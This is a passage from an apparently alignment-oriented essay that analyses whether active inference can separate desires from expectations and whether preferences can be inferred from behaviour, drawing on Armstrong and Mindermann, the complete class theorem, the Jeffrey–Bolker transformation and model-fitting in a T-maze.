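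Some proponents of the theory accept this. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) respond to the worry that the mathematics contains no term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, the paper argues that parts of expected free energy still function as desires, including having the world-to-mind direction of fit. Friston has sometimes defended a more radical view, on which the free-energy principle leaves a "desert landscape" without goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues reply that this follows only if the mechanisms by which creatures minimize free energy rule out desires. If the principle means only that we can describe a creature as minimizing free energy, the creature may do so by having desires and acting on them.

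#### Predictions, set points and plans

A supporter of fixed predictions can make a similar concession by calling them set points, the term Scott Alexander found clearer. The supporter can still hold that people consist of many control systems in layers, and that feeling good or bad reflects how far each system is from its set point. This simple proposal may be true, but it no longer explains wanting in terms of expecting, because a control system can have a set point for company or sleep without containing any prediction that the person will get enough of either.

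People also plan differently around what they expect and what they want. A farmer who predicts rain tonight leaves the sprinklers off, while one who wants rain but doubts it will come turns them on. People mostly plan for the cases in which their predictions come true, but they look for ways that what they want could fail to happen and try to prevent them. In the goal term, the forecast supplies the weights and C supplies the scores. A farmer who used C for both would leave the sprinklers off because he would already expect wet soil.

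Fixing a prediction is also not enough to make a system plan. A network that learns by correcting its errors adjusts the connections behind a prediction to make it more accurate. If a designer freezes one prediction, the network may end up with one persistent false belief about the world. To pursue the frozen prediction, the system must also search for actions that would make it true. Reflexes do this for an arm movement, and a prediction that covers a long sequence, such as the rest of a familiar song, might guide the system through a whole routine. But an agent with a goal a year away and no routine for reaching it has to forecast where different plans would lead and compare these forecasts with the frozen value, which then has the same role as C.

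One could defend the original theory by adding more set points. For example, people seek surprise as well as avoid it, so perhaps one control system expects a certain amount of prediction error and makes a person restless when there is too little. But this system would have to override the others, which reduce prediction error. If the theory has to specify a separate target for each thing people seek, including surprise, prediction error on its own explains little about what they value.

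### Preferences learned by counting

The second premise of the argument from C fails if an agent learns its preferences from the same evidence as its beliefs. The frozen-lake study includes agents of this kind. Each begins with a count $\alpha_i$ for every possible outcome and adds 1 whenever it observes that outcome. If it has observed outcome $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, its preferred distribution is

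$$\tilde{P}(o_i) = \frac{\alpha_i + n_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + n_j)}$$

This is the standard Bayesian way of learning the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, and the agents can learn A in the same way. Sajid and colleagues started every preference count at 1 and let the agent form separate preferences for each time step. Suppose the possible outcomes at the fourth step are the hole, the Frisbee or neither. If an agent was in the hole at that step in each of its first ten episodes, its preferred probability is 11/13, or about 0.85, for the hole and about 0.08 for each of the others.

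The agents had no initial aversion to the hole and could not leave it once they fell in. In one kind of trial, an agent came across the hole first, repeatedly observed itself there and came to prefer it. In another, an agent repeatedly found itself with the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When an agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues describe this agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

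They accept that seeking holes would be undesirable if a designer had given the agent a goal. But in active inference, they count an agent as successful if it learns consistent behaviors and keeps them up over time, which the hole-seeking agent does. This defense depends on the hole being harmless to the agent, because an animal that learned to prefer falling through ice would not survive to keep its behavior up.

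#### The restaurant

Junker and colleagues imagine the same rule at work in an Italian village with one restaurant. A visitor who cannot read the menu tries every dish once, then orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance, spaghetti comes up slightly more often than the rest, so the visitor starts to favor it, which raises its count further. Eventually the visitor concludes that they are the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on.

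Their main objection is that the tally leaves out how the food tastes, so the rule gives a delicious dish and a disgusting one the same credit for each appearance. People can often tell after one bite whether they like something, and some aversions, such as the aversion to pain, may need no learning.

A worked example supports the objection. Suppose there are two dishes, each with a starting count of 1, and the visitor knows exactly what each order will bring, so there is nothing to learn. With a choice precision of 1, the visitor orders each dish with probability equal to its share of the tally. After one plate of spaghetti, the chance of ordering it again is two thirds. The long-run share of evenings with spaghetti is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. With a choice precision of 2, the chance of ordering spaghetti again is 80% after one plate and 90% after two, and the visitor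 is certain to end up ordering the same dish every evening. The visitor's eventual taste therefore depends on early luck and on choice precision.

Defenders could have the agent count bodily responses instead of dishes. The visitor would then favor spaghetti because it produces a pleasant taste, and would stop favoring it if the cook got worse. But if the agent learned to prefer pleasant tastes by counting, a run of bad meals would teach it to prefer unpleasant ones. To prevent this, the preference for pleasant tastes must come from something other than counting.

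Junker and colleagues conclude that preference learning faces a dilemma. If preferences and beliefs respond to the same evidence by the same rule, they will converge, and the visitor will both like and expect spaghetti every evening. The theory then cannot explain how someone comes to like one thing and expect another. If preferences instead have their own learning rule, the theory includes desires separate from beliefs after all. Klein's dilemma about predictions that must be both firm and revisable thus also applies to C.

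Expecting and wanting remain partly distinct even when the agent learns C by counting outcomes. The A matrix represents what the agent observes in each state, while C represents how often it has observed each outcome overall. If the visitor moves to a town with two restaurants and learns that only one serves spaghetti, they can expect rice at the other and still prefer spaghetti. When the visitor chooses a restaurant, C works like a desire. Over the years, though, C changes with the visitor's circumstances as a belief would, so its direction of fit depends on the timescale.

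People tend to encounter what they like because competent adults arrange their lives to get what they want. Counting how they spend their evenings can therefore reveal a good deal about their tastes. But the tastes produce the pattern, and the counting rule reverses this cause and effect. It goes wrong for people who have little control over what happens to them.

### Three hard cases

#### Someone who expects to fail

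Jan Kulveit's essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) describes a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. This person may act in ways that bring them about, because doing so reduces prediction error. Kulveit uses the case to argue that beliefs and motivations are hard to disentangle.

With fixed predictions, the case works as Kulveit describes. The discrete model also allows another explanation, in which someone gives up on an outcome but still wants it. A student's C might give passing an exam a probability of 0.9 and failing 0.1, and give feeling rested 0.6 and feeling tired 0.4. The student thinks that studying would raise the chance of passing only from 10% to 15%. If the result would teach the student nothing, only the goal term matters. Studying then gains 0.05 times log 9, or 0.11, from the better chance of passing, but loses log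 1.5, or 0.41, from being tired. So the student doesn't study, and probably fails. With the same C, if the student thought that studying would raise the chance to 60%, the gain would be 1.10 and the student would study.

Offering the student a passing grade for no work would distinguish the two explanations. A student who has given up would accept it, but one whose prediction of failure acted as a goal would refuse it or find a way to spoil it. Some people do seem to sabotage themselves like this, but that alone does not confirm the theory. In the comments below the essay, Kulveit suggests that people are biased toward actions that prove their models right, even when doing so harms them. A critic replies that social creatures may benefit from being seen to be right, and that the habit could persist when nobody is watching.

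The critic therefore proposes testing an animal that isn't social. The animal tries to raise its paw as high as possible while false feedback makes it think the paw is lower than it is. The experimenter then restores the true feedback. If the animal acts to confirm its expectations, it should first lower the paw to where it had believed the paw was, and then try to raise it again. The critic notes that this result would still be ambiguous, because an animal that discovers it is doing better than it thought may stop trying so hard. The critic adds that the experiment would test only one version of active inference, since other versions can reproduce ordinary expected utility maximization.

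#### A smoker who expects to relapse

A woman who has given up smoking may expect to relapse and still want not to. The discrete model can represent her expectation and her preference separately, and can also explain why she is right to expect a relapse. Suppose smoking scores 1 unit worse than abstaining by her own preferences, but habit favors smoking by nine to one. With a choice precision of 1, her probability of smoking is 77%. If throwing away her cigarettes makes smoking another 1.5 units worse, the probability falls to 42%.

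Habit may not be the whole explanation. Yon and colleagues cite research on addiction in which people expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. According to this research, separate mechanisms determine how pleasant people expect a drug to be and how strongly they feel drawn to it. Yon and colleagues describe a similar pattern in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where people feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These findings count against treating desires as expectations, and they also pose a problem for a model with a single C. The smoker may be drawn to a cigarette that she doesn't expect to enjoy, and also want to be free of the craving. A modeler has to decide whether the craving belongs in C, in the habit prior or somewhere else, and each choice gives a different account of what the smoker wants.

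#### A prisoner used to confinement

The last case is a man who went to prison at 25 and has been there ever since. Suppose his preferences come from counting where he has spent each night of his life. After two years in prison, the cell has a preferred probability of about 0.07. It reaches 0.5 on the night he turns 50, and from then on he prefers the cell to freedom. A man who went to prison at 40 would prefer freedom until he was 80. A modeler could change the date of the switch by letting old counts fade or giving freedom a large starting count, but the date still wouldn't depend on what the cell is like.

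Some prisoners come to dread release after many years. The discrete model offers at least three explanations for this, so the dread may support the rule less than it seems to. The explanations predict different responses if a prisoner receives a home, a job and help through his first months outside.

| What has changed | Where it belongs in the model | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
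| He expects to be unable to cope outside | B, his beliefs about what his actions lead to | He is glad to leave once he believes that the help will work |
| He is used to the prison routine | The habit prior | He finds the first weeks hard, then settles as the routine weakens |
| He has come to prefer the cell | C | He would still rather go back |

Counting leads directly to the bottom row. But the first man wants to be free as much as ever, and someone who treated his dread as a preference for the cell would deny him what he wants. The third man's case also raises the problem philosophers call adaptive preferences. If people come to want only what their circumstances allow, it is not obvious that giving them what they want is good for them. An accurate estimate of his C would not settle this, and no one could get that estimate just by watching him in prison, because his daily behavior there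 would fit every row of the table.

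## What behavior can and cannot reveal about preferences

Watching the prisoner could not show whether he feared release, followed a routine or preferred his cell. On one reading of active inference, however, a system's preferences are the states it tends to occupy, so there is nothing more to find out. An observer could then learn what people want by recording how they spend their time.

### Preferences as long-run behavior

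Parts of the literature come close to this reading. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes an intelligent system as producing observations consistent with its "characteristic (i.e., preferred) exchanges" with the world. It scores each outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) refers to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density". For the systems considered there, this density gives the share of time the system spends in each state over the long run.

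Suppose a man with insomnia sleeps badly 300 nights every year. His steady-state density gives a bad night a probability of 0.82. If this is also his preferred distribution, a good night has a surprise of 1.73 and a bad one 0.20. Under that assumption, he prefers bad nights, and a doctor who cured his insomnia would be acting against his preferences.

He also could not fail at anything for long. Failing means living with a different distribution of outcomes from the one he prefers, and on this reading the two are the same by definition. He could have an unusual night, but over a decade his outcomes would have to match his preferences. He would also have no reason to regret his usual nights, because the most frequent outcome always ranks highest.

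*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* lists not being embarrassed among the outcomes for which people have precise preferences. A shy teenager may be embarrassed every day and still have this preference, so it must come from something other than how often the teenager avoids embarrassment. Someone who infers preferences from frequency could use the average over all people instead of one person's own record. A man with insomnia would then count as failing to get the sleep he prefers, but anyone with an unusual taste would also be wrongly counted as failing to get what they prefer.

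Friston and colleagues also describe a more modest use of the steady state, in which an engineer writes a desired steady-state density into an agent's generative model and then solves for behavior that approximates it. Here the density is a target that the agent can fail to reach. But because the engineer chose the target, this approach does not help an observer find out what someone already prefers.

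#### Whether a steady state implies inference

The stronger reading gets much of its appeal from a mathematical argument about systems that have a steady state and a suitable boundary. The argument divides everything into external states such as the weather, sensory states such as those of the skin, active states such as those of the muscles, and internal states such as those of the brain. The sensory and active states form a "Markov blanket" if, once we know them, knowing the internal states gives us no further information about the external ones. The argument then splits the system's motion into a drift toward more probable states and a circulation among equally probable ones, called solenoidal flow. It concludes that the internal and active states change as if to reduce free energy, so we can read the internal states as beliefs about the outside world.

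In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked a 2013 version of this argument step by step. They found that the literature uses two definitions of a Markov blanket, one based on which states directly influence others and one based on which states are statistically independent. A system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. They also give counterexamples that satisfy both definitions but have no suitable free energy. When a suitable free energy does exist, the beliefs it assigns to the internal states can be arbitrarily far from those given by Bayes' rule.

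In their reply to the first version of this critique, Friston and colleagues say that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions, a restriction that early statements of it did not make explicit. They argue that the distance from the correct posterior does not matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change the direction in which it decreases, but they admit that nothing guarantees this. They also say that the beliefs belong to the expected internal states, given the blanket, so the inference appears only on average.

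In a 2021 revision, Biehl and colleagues treat the newer formulation as a different theory, which their counterexamples do not affect. But they object that the blanket alone determines these typical internal states, so it is unclear why we should say that the brain, rather than the skin and muscles, encodes the beliefs.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the argument on very simple systems with linear dynamics, weak connections and random noise. Its conditions held only when agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things. They also found that the average direction of change, given the state of the blanket, can be a poor guide to what a system does, because it leaves out the system's history. In one example, a system spirals in toward a resting point while the average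 direction of change points away from it.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the critics had found an ambiguity in earlier papers but dispute their treatment of surprise and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) finds the critics' derivations largely correct on two points. He conjectures that a version of the principle that describes whole paths through time would restore its explanatory power.

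A proof of this conjecture would show at most that the body of the man with insomnia behaves as if it were drawing inferences, not that he prefers his bad nights. Biehl and colleagues say that their critique does not affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimizes expected free energy, so it does not affect the discrete model. In that model, the preferred distribution C can differ from what usually happens, so an observer has to infer C.

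### One record, many preferences

Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee every afternoon, always gets the drink they choose, and learns nothing from it. Over many years they choose tea 80% of the time. If habit plays no part, the rule by which an active-inference agent picks its plans reduces to

$$\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})} = \left(\frac{\tilde{P}(\text{tea})}{\tilde{P}(\text{coffee})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

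where $\gamma$ is choice precision, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Taking logarithms gives

$$\gamma\,\big[\log \tilde{P}(\text{tea}) - \log \tilde{P}(\text{coffee})\big] = \log 4 \approx 1.386$$

The record fixes this product but neither of its factors.

| Choice precision | Gap in log preference | Preferred probability of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
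| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Someone who strongly prefers tea but chooses carelessly can pick it just as often, say on 80% of afternoons, as someone who slightly prefers it and chooses carefully. Ten more years of observations would make the estimate of that percentage more precise but would not distinguish between the two people. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value, and the strength of the preference is not identifiable here.

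Habit adds another unknown. Someone who has no preference between the drinks, but whose habit favors tea by four to one, also chooses tea 80% of the time. If the habit favors tea by nine to one and choice precision is 1, the same 80% rate implies a preferred probability of only 0.31 for tea, which means this person prefers coffee but mostly drinks tea out of habit.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar trade-off, since an observer can double every reward, halve the precision and predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a change of scale unproblematic because it preserves the order of preferences. In active inference, the scale also determines how much a person will give up to learn something and whether they will choose a lottery over a guaranteed tea. A helper that knew only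 the order could therefore make the wrong choice for them.

### Beliefs and losses behind the same choice

A different trade-off arises when an observer doesn't know what a person believes. Suppose someone takes an umbrella to work every morning. They may think the probability of rain is 0.2 and regard a soaking as a loss of 10 units, or think the probability is 0.5 and regard a soaking as a loss of 4. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 2 either way. The observer couldn't find out which is true by giving them a heavier umbrella, because in both cases they should carry it as long as the effort is a loss of less than 2.

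A bet may distinguish the two cases. If a ticket pays one dollar when it rains, the person should pay up to 20 cents for it in the first case and 50 cents in the second, assuming a dollar matters equally to them in any weather. If the person in the first case cares four times as much about money on wet days, perhaps because they need taxis then, they should also pay up to 50 cents.

#### The complete class theorem

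Supporters of active inference often appeal to theorems in statistical decision theory that connect behavior with prior beliefs. Abraham Wald proved the first of these in the 1940s, and *What is value* cites a later version by Brown. The theorems concern decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

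Suppose the commuter looks at the sky before leaving. The sky is dark on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Getting soaked is a loss of 10, and carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1. The commuter could follow four rules.

| Rule | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Never carry | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Carry if the sky is dark | 2.8 | 0.2 |
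| Carry if the sky is clear | 8.2 | 0.8 |

Carrying the umbrella only under a clear sky is inadmissible, because carrying it only under a dark one loses less whether or not it rains. The other three rules are admissible. The complete class theorem states that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is either the best one for someone with some prior belief or a limit of such rules. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* cites a version by Ferguson that requires a finite number of possible states of the world and a technical condition.

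If a soaking is a loss of 10, carrying the umbrella only under a dark sky is the best rule for anyone whose prior probability of rain is between about 0.03 and 0.31. If the loss is 4, the range is about 0.08 to 0.57. A commuter with a prior of 0.2 and a loss of 10 would therefore follow the same rule as one with a prior of 0.5 and a loss of 4. The theorem guarantees that some prior and losses justify an admissible rule, but it does not identify the right ones or show that the person holds any such belief. *What is value* also notes that more than one pair of prior and cost function may make a rule optimal.

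Other statements of the theorem are looser. According to *Computational psychiatry*, for any behavior and any reward function, some priors make the behavior optimal. But with the losses in the table, no prior probability of rain makes it best to carry the umbrella only under a clear sky. That rule would make sense only if the commuter took a clear sky as a sign of rain or had different losses, for instance because the commuter uses the umbrella as a sunshade. If we can choose both the beliefs and the losses, we can justify any rule.

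*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the idea to behavior that harms the patient, and asks what she would have to believe for that behavior to be optimal. The question may help a therapist think of explanations, but it will often have several answers, and the behavior alone cannot show which is true. *Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that one could read the theorem as permitting a Bayesian "just so" story about any choice, but still considers it useful in practice, because a clinician could fully characterize a patient by her prior beliefs. That characterization is unique only if the clinician has other grounds for fixing the patient's losses and ruling out the other priors that fit her behavior.

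*What is value* uses the theorem to support replacing cost functions with prior beliefs, which can produce the same behavior. This suggests that active inference can represent the choices of someone with ordinary desires. It also means that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether a cost function or a prior belief produced them.

#### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

In the umbrella example, a bet helped because the observer could assume that money matters equally in any weather. Without such assumptions, an observer can suppose that a person thinks rain is more likely but values its outcomes proportionally less, without changing any of the person's preferences.

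The result comes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which a person ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that this makes desirabilities depend on probabilities. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk on Jeffrey's work, Bolker (1998) gives the corresponding condition that someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ ranks "A or B" between them.

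Let $P$ be the person's probabilities and $V$ their desirabilities. A new pair that gives the same preferences is

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[c\,V(A)+d] \qquad V'(A) = \frac{a\,V(A)+b}{c\,V(A)+d}$$

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants with $ad - bc > 0$. The factor $cV(A)+d$ must be positive for every proposition the person considers possible. It must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Since $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does, the ranking does not change. If $c$ is 0, only the scale of the desirabilities changes. Otherwise the probabilities change too.

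Abram Demski, in *probability is real and value is complex*, illustrates the transformation geometrically, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its desirability. Steeper arrows represent more desirable events, so turning all the arrows by the same angle keeps the events in the same order of desirability, as long as no event ends up with a negative probability.

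In Demski's example, a traveler must choose between a left and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the effect of turning the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

| Event | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
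|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden city (left path) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Bandits (right path) | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Village (right path) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Swamp (left path) | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Before the turn, the left path has a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards, the desirabilities are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveler goes left on either description. But under the new probabilities, the choice of path is evidence about the world. Left World has a probability of 25% if the traveler goes left and 69% if the traveler goes right, whereas before the turn it was 50% for both paths.

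One reader of the post objected that a traveler who considers the worlds equally likely whichever path they take does not have this freedom. An observer who could assume this would reject the second description. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird but regards it as a counterintuitive fact. He notes that some axioms for decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, make the transformation impossible, but in his opinion they are "cheating to rule it out".

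Demski uses the result to argue that preferences alone do not determine which part of them is probability and which is utility. This limit is stronger than the one in the umbrella example, where a new kind of choice might have separated the two possibilities. Here, the two descriptions agree on how the traveler ranks every proposition, so learning more of the ranking would not help. The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then $cV(A)+d$ can stay positive only when $c$ is 0.

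### When the person may be irrational

So far we have assumed that a person chooses sensibly given what they believe and want, apart from noise and habit. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

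Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner therefore can't learn anything about the reward function from the policy.

Suppose a girl plays chess with her brother every Sunday and always loses. The following descriptions predict the same moves in every position.

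| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | She tries to win but plays badly |
| To lose | She chooses against her own wishes, and does that badly too |
| Nothing in particular | She makes the moves she makes, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She does what she most wants at each turn |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She does what she least wants at each turn |

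When many explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the girl's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last three rows add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The pair in the second row adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple.

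The description that most people would accept is probably longer. It has to specify which threats the girl overlooks and how often, and most human biases are harder to describe than a weakness at chess. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover how large this effect is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a reasonable description contains judgments that the policy does not determine.

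Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd descriptions are close to the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Without this condition, someone could invent a language in which the sensible description was a single symbol. They only conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible description is more complex. But even if the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity would not be enough to determine whether the girl wants to win or to lose.

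A machine that acted on the wrong description could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret for some reward function that fits the behavior. Regret is the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total the machine achieves. Watching a person in enough different environments could remove much of the uncertainty if the person acts optimally, but it may not help if their rationality is unknown, because the observer faces the same choice of descriptions in each new environment.

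The fourth description in the table resembles the view that preferences are long-run behavior. Both imply that the girl gets what she wants every Sunday and has nothing to regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" to infer preferences from behavior. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's desires and mistakes.

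### What active inference changes

Active inference supplies a planner, which scores an agent's plans by expected free energy and tends to choose those with lower scores. The model assumes this rule rather than learning it from behavior, and the rule excludes anyone who deliberately chooses against their own wishes.

It also leaves the modeler plenty of freedom. The modeler can set choice precision to 0 and write the girl's moves into her habit prior, so that C plays no part in what she does. Another option is to treat her moves as observations and give the ones she makes a high preferred probability. She can even want to lose again, if she believes her moves help her opponent more than the alternatives would. To learn anything about her preferences, a researcher has to restrict the habits, the beliefs and the list of outcomes in advance. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* accordingly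 calls specifying the subject's model of the task probably the most important step.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls the framework universal because, in theory, one can rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its descriptive assumptions as active inference. It proposes using the framework to compare the assumptions of different models. That is a reasonable use, but a framework this broad does little by itself to narrow down what a person wants. When Sajid and colleagues derived an active inference agent's preferences from a reward function, the agent behaved almost identically to a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, so an observer would have had trouble telling them apart.

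#### What a lottery could reveal

Active inference does offer a way to separate choice precision from preference, because the scale of the preferences affects choices between certain and uncertain outcomes. Suppose the tea drinker can also choose between a certain tea and a lottery that gives tea with probability 0.8 and coffee otherwise, with nothing to learn beyond which drink arrives. Using the product of 1.386 from the daily record, the model predicts

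$$\log\frac{P(\text{lottery})}{P(\text{certain tea})} = 0.500\,\gamma - 0.277$$

The person takes the certain tea 44% of the time with a choice precision of 1 and 33% of the time with a precision of 2. An observer could tell these two cases apart with about 180 such choices, at a 5% risk of error either way. An ordinary noisy reward maximizer lacks the 0.500 term and takes the certain tea 57% of the time whatever the precision, so an observer could learn nothing about the scale from the same experiment.

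The estimate depends heavily on correctly modeling how people treat uncertainty. If the tea drinker is an ordinary noisy maximizer who mildly prefers tea and takes the certain tea 57% of the time, an observer who assumes active inference will calculate a choice precision of 0. To keep the product at 1.386, the observer must conclude that the preference is infinitely strong.

The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation also becomes less of an obstacle to inferring preferences. It changes the probabilities of events, and so changes how uncertain a plan's outcome is and how much the agent expects to learn. An agent that minimizes expected free energy would therefore usually choose differently after the transformation, and an observer could in principle detect this. This again depends on assuming that the agent has a particular attitude to uncertainty and information.

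#### Other kinds of data

Asking people for forecasts is the most direct way to separate their beliefs from their preferences. If the commuter puts the probability of rain at 0.5 and stops taking the umbrella once the effort of carrying it outweighs a loss of 2, getting soaked must be a loss of 4. A researcher can pay people for accurate forecasts to discourage careless or strategic answers, but this again assumes that money matters equally in every outcome.

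Researchers can sometimes distinguish preferences from habits by changing the environment. Suppose the tea drinker keeps the tea in a jar on the left, and a researcher swaps the jars in plain view. Someone who only had a habit of reaching left will now drink tea 20% of the time, while someone who prefers tea will still drink it 80% of the time. The swap can't distinguish a preference for tea from a habit of making tea wherever the jar is, so in that case the researcher has to disrupt the routine in some other way. The researcher could also change the person's beliefs, for example by telling the girl which of her favorite chess moves are mistakes. If she stops making them, she probably wanted to win.

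Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all of these tests, because a sufficiently strange planner can also fit the new behavior. The girl might want to lose but have a rule of doing the opposite of what would help her lose whenever someone gives her advice. People dismiss such explanations without testing them, and a machine would need some equivalent of this judgment.

Asking people what they want is easier than any of these experiments, but a report is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions. A guest may also ask for tea to be polite when the host has already boiled the water. Still, reports can express preferences that a person never manages to act on. The man with insomnia can tell his doctor that he wants to sleep, and the doctor can believe him by assuming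 that people who complain about sleeping badly usually want to sleep better.

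## Methods that estimate preferred distributions from behavior

Researchers can estimate what someone prefers by building an active-inference model of the person and searching for the preferences that make the person's choices most probable. They call this inverting the model, because the model predicts choices from preferences and they work backward. Many combinations of preferences, beliefs and habits fit the same choices, so every method needs an assumption to select one.

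### Fitting a model to choices in a maze

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, a 2016 tutorial by Philipp Schwartenbeck and Karl Friston, works through the procedure on a T-shaped maze. The person starts in the middle. One of the two upper arms probably holds a reward, and the person can't leave an arm after entering it. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm to choose. The person has two moves, enough to look at the cue and then enter an arm.

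1. The researchers write down the person's model of the task. Four locations and two possible places for the reward make eight hidden states, and the person can make seven different observations. The researchers assume that the person knows what each state looks like (A) and what each move does (B).
2. They choose which numbers to leave open. Schwartenbeck and Friston estimate the preferences in C and a number that governs choice precision.
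3. For any values of these numbers, the model gives the probability of each move in light of what the person has seen so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed moves gives the likelihood of the record.
4. They combine the likelihood with a prior over the open numbers and search for the values with the highest posterior probability.
5. They simulate people whose numbers they know, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check that they get the same numbers back.

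If $\theta$ stands for the open numbers and $a_t$ for the move at time $t$, the fourth step maximizes

$$\log P(\theta) + \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, \theta)$$

Like the agent in the theory, the researchers try to infer a hidden cause from what they observe. They observe the person's moves and try to infer the person's C. Schwartenbeck and Friston even use variational free energy for the calculation.

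The maze can separate preference strength from choice precision, which the daily record of tea and coffee could not. In a simplified version with a constant choice precision $\gamma$, the arm that the cue points to yields the reward 90% of the time. The log preference is $c$ for the reward, $-c$ for an empty arm and 0 for everything else. Someone who enters an arm without looking is equally likely to find the reward or nothing, so the expected log preference is 0, the same as for visiting the cue, and only information affects the first move. The cue removes all the uncertainty about where the reward is, which is 0.693 nats, while finding out what an arm contains removes 0.368. The log odds of looking first are therefore $0.325\gamma$, whatever $c$ is. After the cue, the log odds of entering the right arm instead of the wrong one are $1.6c\gamma$. An observer can therefore estimate $\gamma$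 from the first move and use it to estimate $c$ from the second.

This works only if people make some mistakes. In their simulations, Schwartenbeck and Friston set $c$ to 4, which makes the reward about 55 times as probable as a neutral outcome under the preferred distribution. With a choice precision of 1, a person with a $c$ of 4 would enter the wrong arm of the simplified maze about once in 600 trials, and a person with a $c$ of 3 about once in 120. The simulated experiment had 128 trials, so an observer would expect about one mistake from the person with the weaker preference and probably none from the other. A record without mistakes is compatible with any sufficiently strong preference.

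The prior then strongly influences the estimates. Schwartenbeck and Friston use a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/16, which pulls the estimates toward 0 to prevent overfitting. If the choices alone gave an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, this prior would move it to 0.25. In the tutorial's example, the estimates were also closer to the prior mean than the true values were.

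### What a recovery check tests

Schwartenbeck and Friston also simulated two groups of eight people, with a precision parameter that differed by a quarter between the groups. Fitting the model recovered this difference, and they could identify a simulated person's group using the estimates for the others. When they simulated groups that did not differ, the analysis assigned a probability of about 0.7 to there being no difference. Because the same model generated and analyzed the choices, these simulations test the experiment and the fitting procedure, but not whether real people choose this way.

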